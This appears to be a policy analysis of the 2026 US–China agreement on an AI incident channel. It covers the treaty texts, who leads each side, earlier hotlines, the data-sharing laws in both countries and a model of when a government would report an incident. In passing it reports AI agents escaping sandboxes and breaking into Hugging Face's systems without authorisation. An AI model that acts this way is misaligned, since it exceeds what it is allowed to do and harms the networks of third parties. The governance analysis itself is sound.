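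Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the Russian broadcaster RT. The concerns behind the proposal included cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. The Hungarian site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) adds that negotiators had discussed notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of national security. This is the closest that accounts of the talks come to a severity threshold, and the published agreement does not include it.

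Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that the proposal grew out of the near miss in which a chatbot mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear materials, though it concedes that neither government has linked the two. CNN, citing four sources, reported the near miss on September 18, two days before the New York talks began. The timing may have helped Bessent make his case, but the ship story cannot be the source of the idea because he had already announced a safety protocol in May.

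The leaders sounded less committed than their negotiators. On September 24 Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and rely on the Justice Department instead of new guardrails, and he insisted that China held the same position. The Business Times reported in *'Thucydides Trap', Taiwan warning and AI divide* that Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. The next afternoon Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one that night. VietNamNet reported that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed his decision to rename it.

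### The two texts compared

The two governments published separate lists of outcomes, but their wording on AI is close enough to suggest that officials had agreed on most of it beforehand. The American list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes its AI clauses. China's foreign ministry listed AI seventh of eight outcomes, and the commerce ministry added details on September 28.

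| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese government texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the leaders reportedly agreed to use | "AI" |
| Dialogue | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Agreed, for the same purpose |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November; before the end of the month, according to the commerce ministry |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
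| Who leads | Not stated in the AI clauses | He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, according to the commerce ministry |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Agency that runs the channel | Not named | Not named |
| Deadline for a message | None | None |
| Form of a message | Not described | Not described |

The fact sheet describes the dialogue as already existing and the channel as one the two countries have agreed to create. Neither text commits either government to use the channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank and Washington kept quiet, Beijing could complain that the silence went against the purpose of the agreement, but it could not point to a broken promise.

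Without a definition, each government can decide what counts as an incident. Bessent later spoke of alerts about "serious" incidents, a word that appears in neither text. A Huxiu commentary reports an unresolved disagreement about who would judge whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. It gives no source for this, so it is weak evidence about the talks, but any negotiator would have to settle these questions. The commentary also reports that China had not clearly committed to the hotline, even though the dialogue already had a date.

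The lack of a designated agency could cause trouble sooner. If the Chinese authorities traced an intrusion to an American laboratory at three in the morning Washington time, they could try the Treasury, the State Department, the White House or the embassy in Beijing, and the first person to answer might know nothing about AI or lack the authority to reply. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would give. The published clauses mention no telephone, although news reports often describe a "hotline" or a "red telephone". The channel could just as well be two monitored email addresses and a standard form.

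The texts also do not specify whether a government may use the channel to ask questions, which a victim in Hugging Face's position would need to do.

The different names for the technology probably matter less. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American change of terminology, according to *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, a report in Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. The rules would still need to state that "SI incident" covers ordinary AI agents. Otherwise an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing escape could argue that the system was not superintelligent.

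### Who leads on each side

The two countries' trade negotiators run the dialogue. *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, a summary of the commerce ministry's statement in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes it as part of the economic and trade consultation mechanism that He and Bessent lead. The ministry counts their September conversation as the dialogue's first session. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* had already reported this on September 24, before either government published the summit outcomes.

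Some reports count the talks differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* says the US administration believes the November talks would be the first. But the White House's own text refers to the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese count better.

This arrangement differs from the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials led, and from Sheehan's expectation that China would send its economic planning agency or the foreign ministry's arms control department. The practical case for it is that Bessent and He already meet often, so they can resolve a misunderstanding over AI without first having to establish a working relationship. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and his September meetings with He were part of the eighth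 round of trade consultations.

The drawback is that the AI dialogue now depends on trade relations. The tariff truce runs only until January 10, 2027. If it collapses, the people responsible for keeping the AI dialogue calm will also be arguing about tariffs. Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

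Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither is likely to run the channel around the clock or read the first message about a runaway agent. China's foreign ministry speaks publicly for the dialogue, and the Super Intelligence Force is building the American reporting system, but neither government has named an office that would connect these bodies to the channel.

Neither the US center nor CnAISDA has a role in the official texts. Triolo's suggestion that technical staff might work through existing safety institutions comes closest to giving them one, but he spoke as a private analyst. The US center is also at a disadvantage because it belongs to the Commerce Department, while the Treasury handles the China talks. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council even wrote the Commerce Department's November rule on access to chips. If the center helps with incidents, it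 will probably have to be at another department's request.

### From the September agreement to Shenzhen

The Chinese foreign ministry was cautious about the agreement from the start. On September 28 a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether a narrow arrangement on safety and warnings was closer to the American approach than to China's broader plans for governing AI. Guo did not answer directly. According to Zaobao, he said the United Nations should remain the main channel for global AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue. This position lets Beijing treat the bilateral talks as useful without presenting them as a substitute for its multilateral program.

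Bessent gave the fullest American account on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He said nothing about the channel except that the two sides had agreed to establish it, which was already known in September.

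The exchange on testing is the part of the speech that best matches the skills of the US center and CnAISDA's members. It would also be easier to start with than live incidents, because evaluators could compare how they check whether an agent can escape from a sandbox, without revealing that a particular company's agent had done so. Bessent did not say who would take part.

The trade side of the relationship had moved further. Trump and Xi had "created two new institutions", a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the prepared text. The leaders chartered the Board of Trade in May, and it first met six months later, by video on November 13. At that pace, the incident channel would begin work in about March 2027. The comparison is rough because a channel needs fewer people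 than a trade board but more agreement about secret information.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that also covered farm purchases, energy and Iran. The Chinese readout contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026, citing the official news agency Xinhua). This was close to what he had said in Washington, with more emphasis on coordination.

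The American account came mostly from interviews. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, and that he announced "joint guardrails" on November 20. He did not explain what the guardrails were. In September he had wanted to leave AI alone.

Bessent was more specific, but only about the armed forces. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying later in the same interview that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. These versions differ considerably, since a system that chose a target for a single drone strike without human involvement would break the first rule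 but perhaps not the second. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so the only evidence for its exact terms is Bessent's account.

Frudd quotes Bessent as saying in the same interview that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks, but a Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident to him could reasonably worry about how he would describe it on television.

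Reports of the summit cover the incident channel much less than military AI. Just before the summit, The Straits Times carried an AFP report that the leaders would try to bring the hotline "closer to fruition". Accounts of the summit itself do not mention an operator, an opening date or a message sent through the channel, so it still seems to have been a plan in late November.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that both sides had confirmed the November dialogue session for November 27. Their teams had been working, partly online, on the agenda and list of participants. The date comes from this one report, which appeared before the session was due, so it does not show whether the session took place or how it went.

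VOA's experts had thought that session would be a success if officials merely exchanged information about recent incidents, safety practices and the risks each side saw. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called that conversation "the low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, the channel may start as a list of telephone numbers and remain one for some time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives officials another deadline.

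### The military hotline

The United States and China have set up emergency lines before, but these have often failed in a crisis. In 1998 the two countries agreed on a direct line between their presidents. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take his call until a week after the bombing. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador had great difficulty reaching senior Chinese officials by telephone in the first hours.

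The two defense ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. Its best-known failure came on February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, later saying that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

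The equipment worked in 2023, but Beijing chose not to use it. There are two common explanations for such choices. Chinese officials may not want to speak to a foreign counterpart before the party's leaders have settled on a position, because a wrong answer could end a career. China also tends to withdraw military contact to show displeasure. It canceled or suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication only in November 2023. Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage reckless driving, since a reliable line might make the United States more willing to operate close to China.

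Beijing would have a stronger reason to answer a call about an AI incident than it had in these cases. If Washington called to say that an American company's agent was loose in a Chinese network, Beijing would learn something it needed to protect itself, whereas Austin was offering to explain American conduct that had already angered China. Such a call would also be far less threatening to the person who answered, who would only need to take down the details.

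But a call in the other direction would be much more like the one in 2023. If Washington found an unknown agent in an American network and asked Beijing whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of it, an honest answer could be an admission of fault. The Chinese official might have to consult the CAC, the laboratory and the party leadership before replying, and silence would look like guilt. A written message could reduce this problem if the first reply were a standard one confirming only receipt, which a duty officer could send without knowing whose agent it was. Each side would then have to avoid reading too much into a slow second reply.

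### The cybercrime hotline of 2015

The 2015 agreement on cybercrime is a closer precedent, because it dealt with intrusions whose source was hard to prove. During Xi's state visit that September, he and President Obama agreed that each country would respond to the other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity. They set up a ministerial dialogue to review those responses and a hotline for problems in handling the requests.

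This arrangement was far more specific than the one announced in 2026. The secretary of homeland security and the attorney general were to lead the American side, and an official of ministerial rank was to lead the Chinese side. China's ministries of public security, state security and justice would also take part, as would the internet regulator later known abroad as the CAC. The two sides were to meet twice a year. Officials on both sides therefore knew which departments would handle a request, and they could complain to ministers if nobody answered.

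The ministers' dialogue had met three times by December 2016 and worked out guidelines for requests. The first Trump administration replaced it with a law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue, which met in October 2017, when both governments committed to keep using the hotline. The meetings then stopped as relations worsened over trade and American officials accused China of breaking another 2015 promise, not to support cyber theft of commercial secrets. There is little public evidence that the hotline ever helped with a major incident, though outsiders might not know of any successes.

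The experience of the cybercrime hotline suggests that detailed procedures are not enough. The hotline had named owners and survived a change of American president, but it lost most of its value when the ministers stopped meeting. The AI channel's leaders meet often but have so far published no procedures. The channel also depends on those meetings, which a trade dispute could again end.

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The record of both hotlines supports this. Officials who exchange routine messages every month will notice when an address stops working or a counterpart changes jobs, and replying will seem less like a political concession. But a habit offers limited protection, because Beijing has ended established contacts before to make a point.

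### The international network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes already have a forum for technical cooperation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but China is not a member. The founding members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They announced their intention to work together in Seoul in May 2024 and held their first full meeting in San Francisco that November.

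In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The group dropped "Safety" from its name, as the US center had six months earlier. The new name describes the work fairly well, since members run joint tests to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same model, and why they sometimes do not. One exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin. Another, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

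These exercises could be very useful after an incident, because institutes that have already agreed on how to run and score a test of an agent can more easily check each other's explanations of why an agent misbehaved. American and Japanese evaluators have had some practice at this, but no comparable official program exists for American and Chinese evaluators. After an incident, they would have to settle basic questions of method while their governments waited for an answer.

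When the network first met, China had no body presented as its AI safety institute, so the founders had a simple reason to leave it out. CnAISDA removed that reason three months later. Since then the main obstacles have probably been political, especially on the American side, where the US center's mandate treats Chinese systems as an adversary's. China prefers to work through the United Nations, which may also make it reluctant to join a group that Western governments founded without it. Individual institutes can still deal with each other directly, and the testing exchange that Bessent described could give China some of what it misses by staying outside the network.

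Membership would not provide urgent warnings, however, because the network exists to improve measurement and its public program does not include an emergency reporting system. Australia is a member but got no earlier warning of the Medicare breach as a result. Even if CnAISDA joined, Beijing would still need the bilateral channel to find out quickly whose agent was in its computers.

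## Laws and contracts that limit what can be shared

A full file on an AI incident would contain the time and place, the systems the agent entered, the model's identity, the logs of its actions, the vulnerability it exploited and perhaps the model's weights or details of its training. Very little of this is illegal for one government to share with another. The strictest Chinese and American rules apply to companies, laboratories and universities. Most rules for officials require only an approval, which they could often get in advance. The US center is part of a government, but most of CnAISDA's members are institutes and universities that would have to follow the stricter rules.

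### Chinese rules on data leaving the country

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Those authorities answer foreign requests under treaties or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. If the FBI asked a Beijing laboratory for an agent's logs, the laboratory would need permission to send them, but the competent ministry could send them on its own authority. In the most serious cases, a company that shared data without approval could be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business license.

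It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a report to the US center. NIST has no police powers, so a Chinese laboratory could argue that the article does not apply. But the Commerce Department, the center's parent agency, investigates violations of export controls, and the Justice Department's new task force works with the officials who are building the American reporting system. A careful Chinese lawyer would probably advise the laboratory to ask for approval.

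A second set of rules covers "important data", meaning data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. A company needs a security assessment from the CAC before sending such data abroad. The CAC has 45 working days after accepting an application, and can take longer in complex cases, which is too slow for an urgent notification. However, a company does not have to apply for data that no regulator has designated as important, so an AI laboratory could probably send many of its own logs abroad without an assessment.

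Data from a victim's systems is more likely to be a problem. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, advises foreign managers that operators of critical infrastructure must in principle keep important data in China and pass an assessment before exporting it. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company, it would be very hard to send the American developer a plan of the company's network, even if the plan would help the investigation. These rules are written for those who handle data in the course of business, so the CAC would probably not have to put its own messages to Washington through the nine-week assessment.

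China's State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, also applies to officials. It defines a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that has been designated by legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set period. Any part of an incident file could qualify, even the date, if it showed that a military network had failed. State bodies can share secrets with foreigners under national rules, so the law adds another approval requirement, though it may involve an official who has never heard of the incident channel. The 2024 revision also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still do some harm if they leaked. A regulator's private assessment of a company might well be one.

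Weights and training methods could raise one more question, because China requires licenses to export certain listed technologies, including some kinds of AI.

American companies face a separate risk under Chinese law. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, make people liable for handling data outside China in ways that harm Chinese security or the lawful interests of Chinese citizens. An American company that told a Chinese ministry its agent had copied a hospital's records might be supplying evidence for a case against itself.

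### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

The clearest ban in either country applies to software flaws. In July 2021, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which include hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, lists them as still in force in its entry *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*.

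A company that provides a network product must report a flaw in it to MIIT's information-sharing platform within two days. The report gives the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to the translation in the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). Sources differ on who must report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, assigns the duty to network operators, while Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, assign it only to product providers and say operators must verify and repair flaws. The text of the rules supports Duan and Xie.

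The authorities seem to expect more than the text requires. In late 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and reported it to the software's maintainers abroad. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported the flaw to them. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take this as a sign that researchers must also tell MIIT about flaws in other companies' products.

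The rules on sending information abroad apply to organizations and individuals that look for or collect flaws. In Duan and Xie's translation, these groups and individuals may not provide "undisclosed information about security vulnerabilities in network products to overseas organizations or individuals", except to the product's provider. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the rules as prohibiting disclosure to foreign entities, without mentioning this important exception. When Bloomberg reporters asked, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the rules "explicitly support" reporting flaws directly to product providers, including foreign ones, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

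If the agents that entered Hugging Face had belonged to a laboratory in Shanghai, the laboratory could have told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package server, but it could not have given Hugging Face or the US center the technical details before they became public. It could still have warned Hugging Face that the laboratory's agents were outside its control and might be using stolen credentials, because that warning would not describe a flaw in a network product.

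The ban also limits what CnAISDA could do. If the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory or the Tsinghua evaluators found a flaw through testing, they would count as organizations that look for flaws. They could not send the flaw to their American colleagues before it became public, even under a cooperation agreement between CnAISDA and the US center. The clause has no approval procedure, but the ban ends once a flaw is public, and the rules let the authorities publish one early after an assessment.

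The rules do not clearly prevent a ministry from telling the US government about a flaw. They apply to product providers, network operators and those who find, collect or publish flaws, while MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security are listed as supervisors. China's national computer emergency response team is a borderline case because it collects flaws for a vulnerability database it runs. Cary and Del Rosso report that it has incident-response arrangements with at least 31 foreign counterparts, though the countries are unknown. A direct instruction from MIIT would be the simplest way to settle whether the team could use the incident channel.

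It is also uncertain how far the rules apply to AI models. A coding error in a model's sandbox is an ordinary software flaw, but a model's tendency to break rules when given an impossible task is harder to fit into a form with a field for a product's version number. Chinese evaluators could therefore argue that they may discuss such behavior with foreigners as long as they leave out any flaw the model exploited.

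Information sent to China can also trigger the two-day duty. If the US center told a Chinese software company about a flaw in its product, the company would have to report the flaw to MIIT. MIIT's platform forwards reports to a Ministry of Public Security center and to the national emergency response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that partners with access to the team's database include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Cary and Del Rosso do not trace a particular flaw through this route to a particular attack.

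The Atlantic Council found no significant effect from the rules on reports to most of the foreign software makers it studied, although critics had expected the rules to cut such companies off from Chinese research. The main exception was Microsoft, where the reports it credited to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 fell from 691 to 11. That drop began in July 2020, more than a year before the rules took effect and a month after the United States put Qihoo on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The Atlantic Council considers the listing the more convincing explanation. This is only one company, but it suggests that American trade restrictions can stop safety information from reaching Americans even when no law forbids Chinese researchers from sending it.

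### American export controls and official secrets

American export controls apply to technical information as well as goods, so emailing controlled technology to China counts as an export. Published information is exempt. Most of an incident notification also falls outside the controls, because details such as the date of the incident or the name of a hospital don't count as technology.

The Commerce Department also controls exports of some technology connected with hacking tools, but its rules exempt reporting a vulnerability to whoever is responsible for fixing it and exchanging necessary information about a cyber incident with those who coordinate the repair. An American company could therefore explain to a Chinese victim how an agent got in, but the exemptions would not let it include a working copy of the attack software.

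Model weights are much harder to share. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a January rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Other controls can still apply, for example when the recipient is linked to the Chinese military. Even where the law allows sharing, a company would have strong commercial reasons to refuse.

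BAAI, a CnAISDA member, is on the same blacklist as Qihoo, so an American sender could need a license to give it controlled technology that another member could receive without one. Sending a file to CnAISDA would therefore be risky unless the sender knew which of the eight institutions would open it. There is an exception for exports that federal agencies make to carry out lawful programs with foreign governments. It might cover messages the US government sends through the incident channel, but the Commerce Department would have to confirm that.

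Classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. OpenAI's logs on its own computers are not classified, but a report that combined them with intercepted Chinese communications would be. The center's tests in classified environments could also produce classified findings about a model that later caused an incident. The right officials can approve sharing classified information with a foreign government, but they would usually find it easier to remove the classified part. For example, Washington could tell Beijing that a Chinese agent was in an American network without revealing how it knew.

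American agencies put the software flaws they discover through a separate review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh public safety against a flaw's value for intelligence or military use. Recorded Future writes that the process generally favors disclosure, but Greg Austin, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, told Insurance Journal that American agencies also keep some flaws for their own operations. If an AI agent exploited a flaw that an American agency was already using, the agency would have a reason to object to disclosing it.

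### Company secrets held by the US center

The Trade Secrets Act is the American law most likely to stop the center from forwarding a company's report. The act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information learned at work, unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". Penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The act could easily cover an unreleased model's capabilities and the logs of its reasoning, and it might even cover the model's identity if its existence were still confidential.

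The act prevents a CAISI employee from telling a Chinese ministry about OpenAI's model without permission, but it does not prevent OpenAI from doing so itself. A company's written consent would remove most of the difficulty, as would a statute or valid regulation authorizing the disclosure. The September agreement with China is probably not enough, since its published text does not mention companies' confidential information.

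The center's agreements with developers may impose further limits. Their confidentiality terms do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a developer must approve each disclosure or whether the center may share information without approval in an emergency. A developer that gives the center access to an unreleased model is unlikely to expect details of it to reach the Chinese government. Getting consent during an incident could take hours, especially if the developer's lawyers were preparing for a lawsuit. The parties could avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand on a short list of facts the center may share.

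Contracts with customers can cause similar delays. The July logs, for instance, may contain data from the uninvolved customer whose sandbox the agents used. A company might have to remove such data before sharing the logs, even with its own government.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, by contrast, protects companies that share information. It lets them exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the signs of a particular intrusion, and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government. The act shields them from certain lawsuits and from antitrust liability, and they keep any trade secret protection for what they share. It also exempts the information from disclosure under public records laws and restricts federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity purposes, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's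 summary, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The statute permits a few other uses, including preventing death or serious injury.

As of December 1, 2026, Congress had not extended the act past December 11. The act had lapsed twice before, first from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on February 3, 2026. A stopgap funding law that he signed on September 2 set the current expiration date. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

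Two bills could still extend the act. The House version of the annual defense policy bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Another stopgap funding bill could include a shorter extension. The White House suggested funding the government through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. On December 1 the two parties were still arguing over money for the war with Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, so the act could lapse again for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

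Even if Congress renews the act, its protection from lawsuits will not cover information shared with the Chinese government. The act applies to sharing with federal agencies and "non-federal entities", and it defines the latter to exclude foreign powers. An American company could still send a Chinese ministry the addresses its agent had used, but without that protection.

It is less clear whether the US government can pass this information on to other countries. The act does not list foreign governments among its recipients, but helping another country stop an intrusion could reasonably count as a cybersecurity purpose. American agencies do share such information widely. After Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers backed by the Chinese state, broke into American telecommunications networks, work between companies and the FBI led to information being shared with 80 other countries, according to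 *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. The case is a useful precedent for the speed and scale of sharing, but it does not settle the legal question, because Wiley Rein does not specify how much of the information companies had submitted under the act.

The act is also a poor fit for the AI-specific parts of a file. An agent's internet addresses and break-in methods would probably count as threat indicators, but the training history that made it ignore a rule probably would not. If a company gave the center a full account of its model's behavior, the act might protect only part of it.

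If the act lapses, sharing will still be legal, but companies will have more reason to wait for legal review first, and the US government may receive less information that it could pass on. The Treasury has a particular interest in avoiding this because Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities, depends on the act's protections, as industry groups told House leaders in July.

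### The smallest useful message

A first warning can leave out nearly everything these rules protect. It could read: "An AI agent run by a company in our country entered a hospital network in yours at 02:00 UTC on July 11. It is still active. We have found no sign that anyone ordered this. Block the attached addresses and call this number."

The message does not name the company or the model, or describe a software flaw. If a Chinese ministry sent it, neither Article 36 nor the ban on sharing software flaws would block it, but an official would still have to check it for state secrets. If the US government sent it, it should not need an export license, but officials would have to leave out classified sources and get the company's consent to share any confidential facts.

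The same rules allow a short question in the other direction, such as whether a list of addresses belongs to a laboratory in the other country. A victim's government may not want to identify a military or intelligence network that was breached, but it can usually send the intruder's addresses without naming the network.

The victim will also want to know how the agent got in, and that information can go through the maker of the flawed product instead of the warning. Both countries let a company report a flaw directly to the maker, even a foreign one, and the maker can then send a repair to its customers, including the victim. This would be slower than describing the flaw in the warning, and a victim might have to disconnect its systems while it waited. But it would avoid the strictest Chinese rule, and neither government would have to tell the other about an unrepaired flaw.

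Officials could clear most of the wording before any incident. If secrecy officers in both countries approved a blank form, and American developers consented in advance to sharing the facts it asks for, the duty officer would only have to check the answers. CnAISDA's members could help write the form, but a ministry would have to send it.

In the table, "ban" means there is no apparent way to get a disclosure approved, and "approval" means an official or the company concerned can allow it.

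| Part of the file | Chinese rules | American rules | In a first warning between governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Approval if a state secret | Approval if classified; company consent if the center learned it in confidence | Yes |
| Affected systems | Approval: CAC assessment if a company exports important data; secrecy check for officials | Approval if classified | Yes, in general terms |
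| Model identity | No specific ban; approval if a state secret | Company consent for a confidential model, under the Trade Secrets Act and possibly the center's agreements | No; the country and the fact that it is an AI agent are enough |
| Logs | Approval: Article 36 for foreign courts and police; CAC assessment for important data | Company consent before the center releases them; approval if classified; the 2015 act does not protect a company that sends them to Beijing | Only the addresses to block |
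| Exploited vulnerability | Ban on finders telling anyone abroad except the product's provider before disclosure; no clear ban on ministries | Export exemption for reports to those making the repair; internal review of flaws that agencies find | No; the maker gets it separately |
| Weights or training details | Approval: possible export license; secrecy check | Approval: possible export license; company consent before the center releases them | No |

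## Why each side might withhold or distrust a report

Even where the law allows a warning, a government may prefer to keep quiet, and the government that receives a warning may not believe it. Each problem makes the other worse, because a government has little reason to admit an accident if the other side will call the admission a lie.

### When a report is worth its cost

Suppose an American company's agent has misbehaved in a way that concerns China. If Washington keeps quiet, there is some chance, p, that Beijing will discover the incident or misread the traces it finds. That would do damage, D, perhaps through retaliation or the collapse of the trade truce. Telling Beijing has a cost too, C, which includes embarrassment, possible lawsuits against the company and whatever the report gives away about an unreleased model. Washington should then notify Beijing when:

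p × D > C

Beijing faces the same choice when a Chinese agent misbehaves. The numbers in the table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Intrusion into the other country's network | Failure inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that silence is discovered or misread (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Damage that would follow (D) | 100 | 60 |
| Expected loss from silence (p × D) | 80 | 3 |
| Cost of disclosure (C) | 30 | 20 |
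| Better choice for the sender | Notify | Keep quiet |

In the first example, the victim will probably notice the intrusion, as Hugging Face did. Silence avoids a loss of 30 units but risks an expected loss of 80, so notifying is better as long as the chance of discovery is above 30%. In the second, an agent escapes its sandbox on a laboratory's own network, and staff delete it before it reaches the internet. The other government could learn of this only through a leak or a spy. Reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery exceeded one in three or the loss from reporting fell below 3 units.

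The sender's losses are easier to change. A description of the escape reveals very little if it is sent some months later and leaves out the company and the model. But the inequality includes only the sender's losses. A laboratory in Shanghai might have the same flaw in its sandbox and badly need the warning, but that benefit does not affect Washington's decision unless Washington expects similar warnings in return.

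The company weighs whether to report before its government does. It may lose customers if the intrusion comes out, but it will not bear most of the diplomatic damage. If its share of the 100 units is only 20, its expected loss from silence is 16, which is less than the 30 it would lose by reporting. It will therefore keep quiet about an incident that its government would want to report. This supports Paul Triolo's point to VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

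The inequality also assumes that the other side believes the report. Let q be the chance that it does. Once Washington has sent the message, Beijing certainly knows about the incident, so a disbelieved report brings on the full damage. Washington should then notify only when:

p × D > C + (1 − q) × D

If Beijing is 90% likely to believe the report in the first example, the expected loss from sending it is 40, compared with 80 from staying silent. If Beijing is only 40% likely to believe it, the expected loss from sending it rises to 90, and silence becomes the better choice. This comparison probably overstates the case for silence, since a government caught hiding an intrusion would look worse than one whose honest report was doubted. Still, distrust can stop a government from sending a report it would otherwise have good reason to send.

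### Telling an accident from a cover story

Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, distinguished AI incidents that are accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from those that are deliberate attacks using AI. A victim often cannot tell which has occurred. A government caught using an AI agent to spy on a rival could say that a company lost control of the agent and nobody ordered the intrusion. An honest government would say the same after an accident. If both would say this, Beijing would learn almost nothing from the message about whether the intrusion was deliberate.

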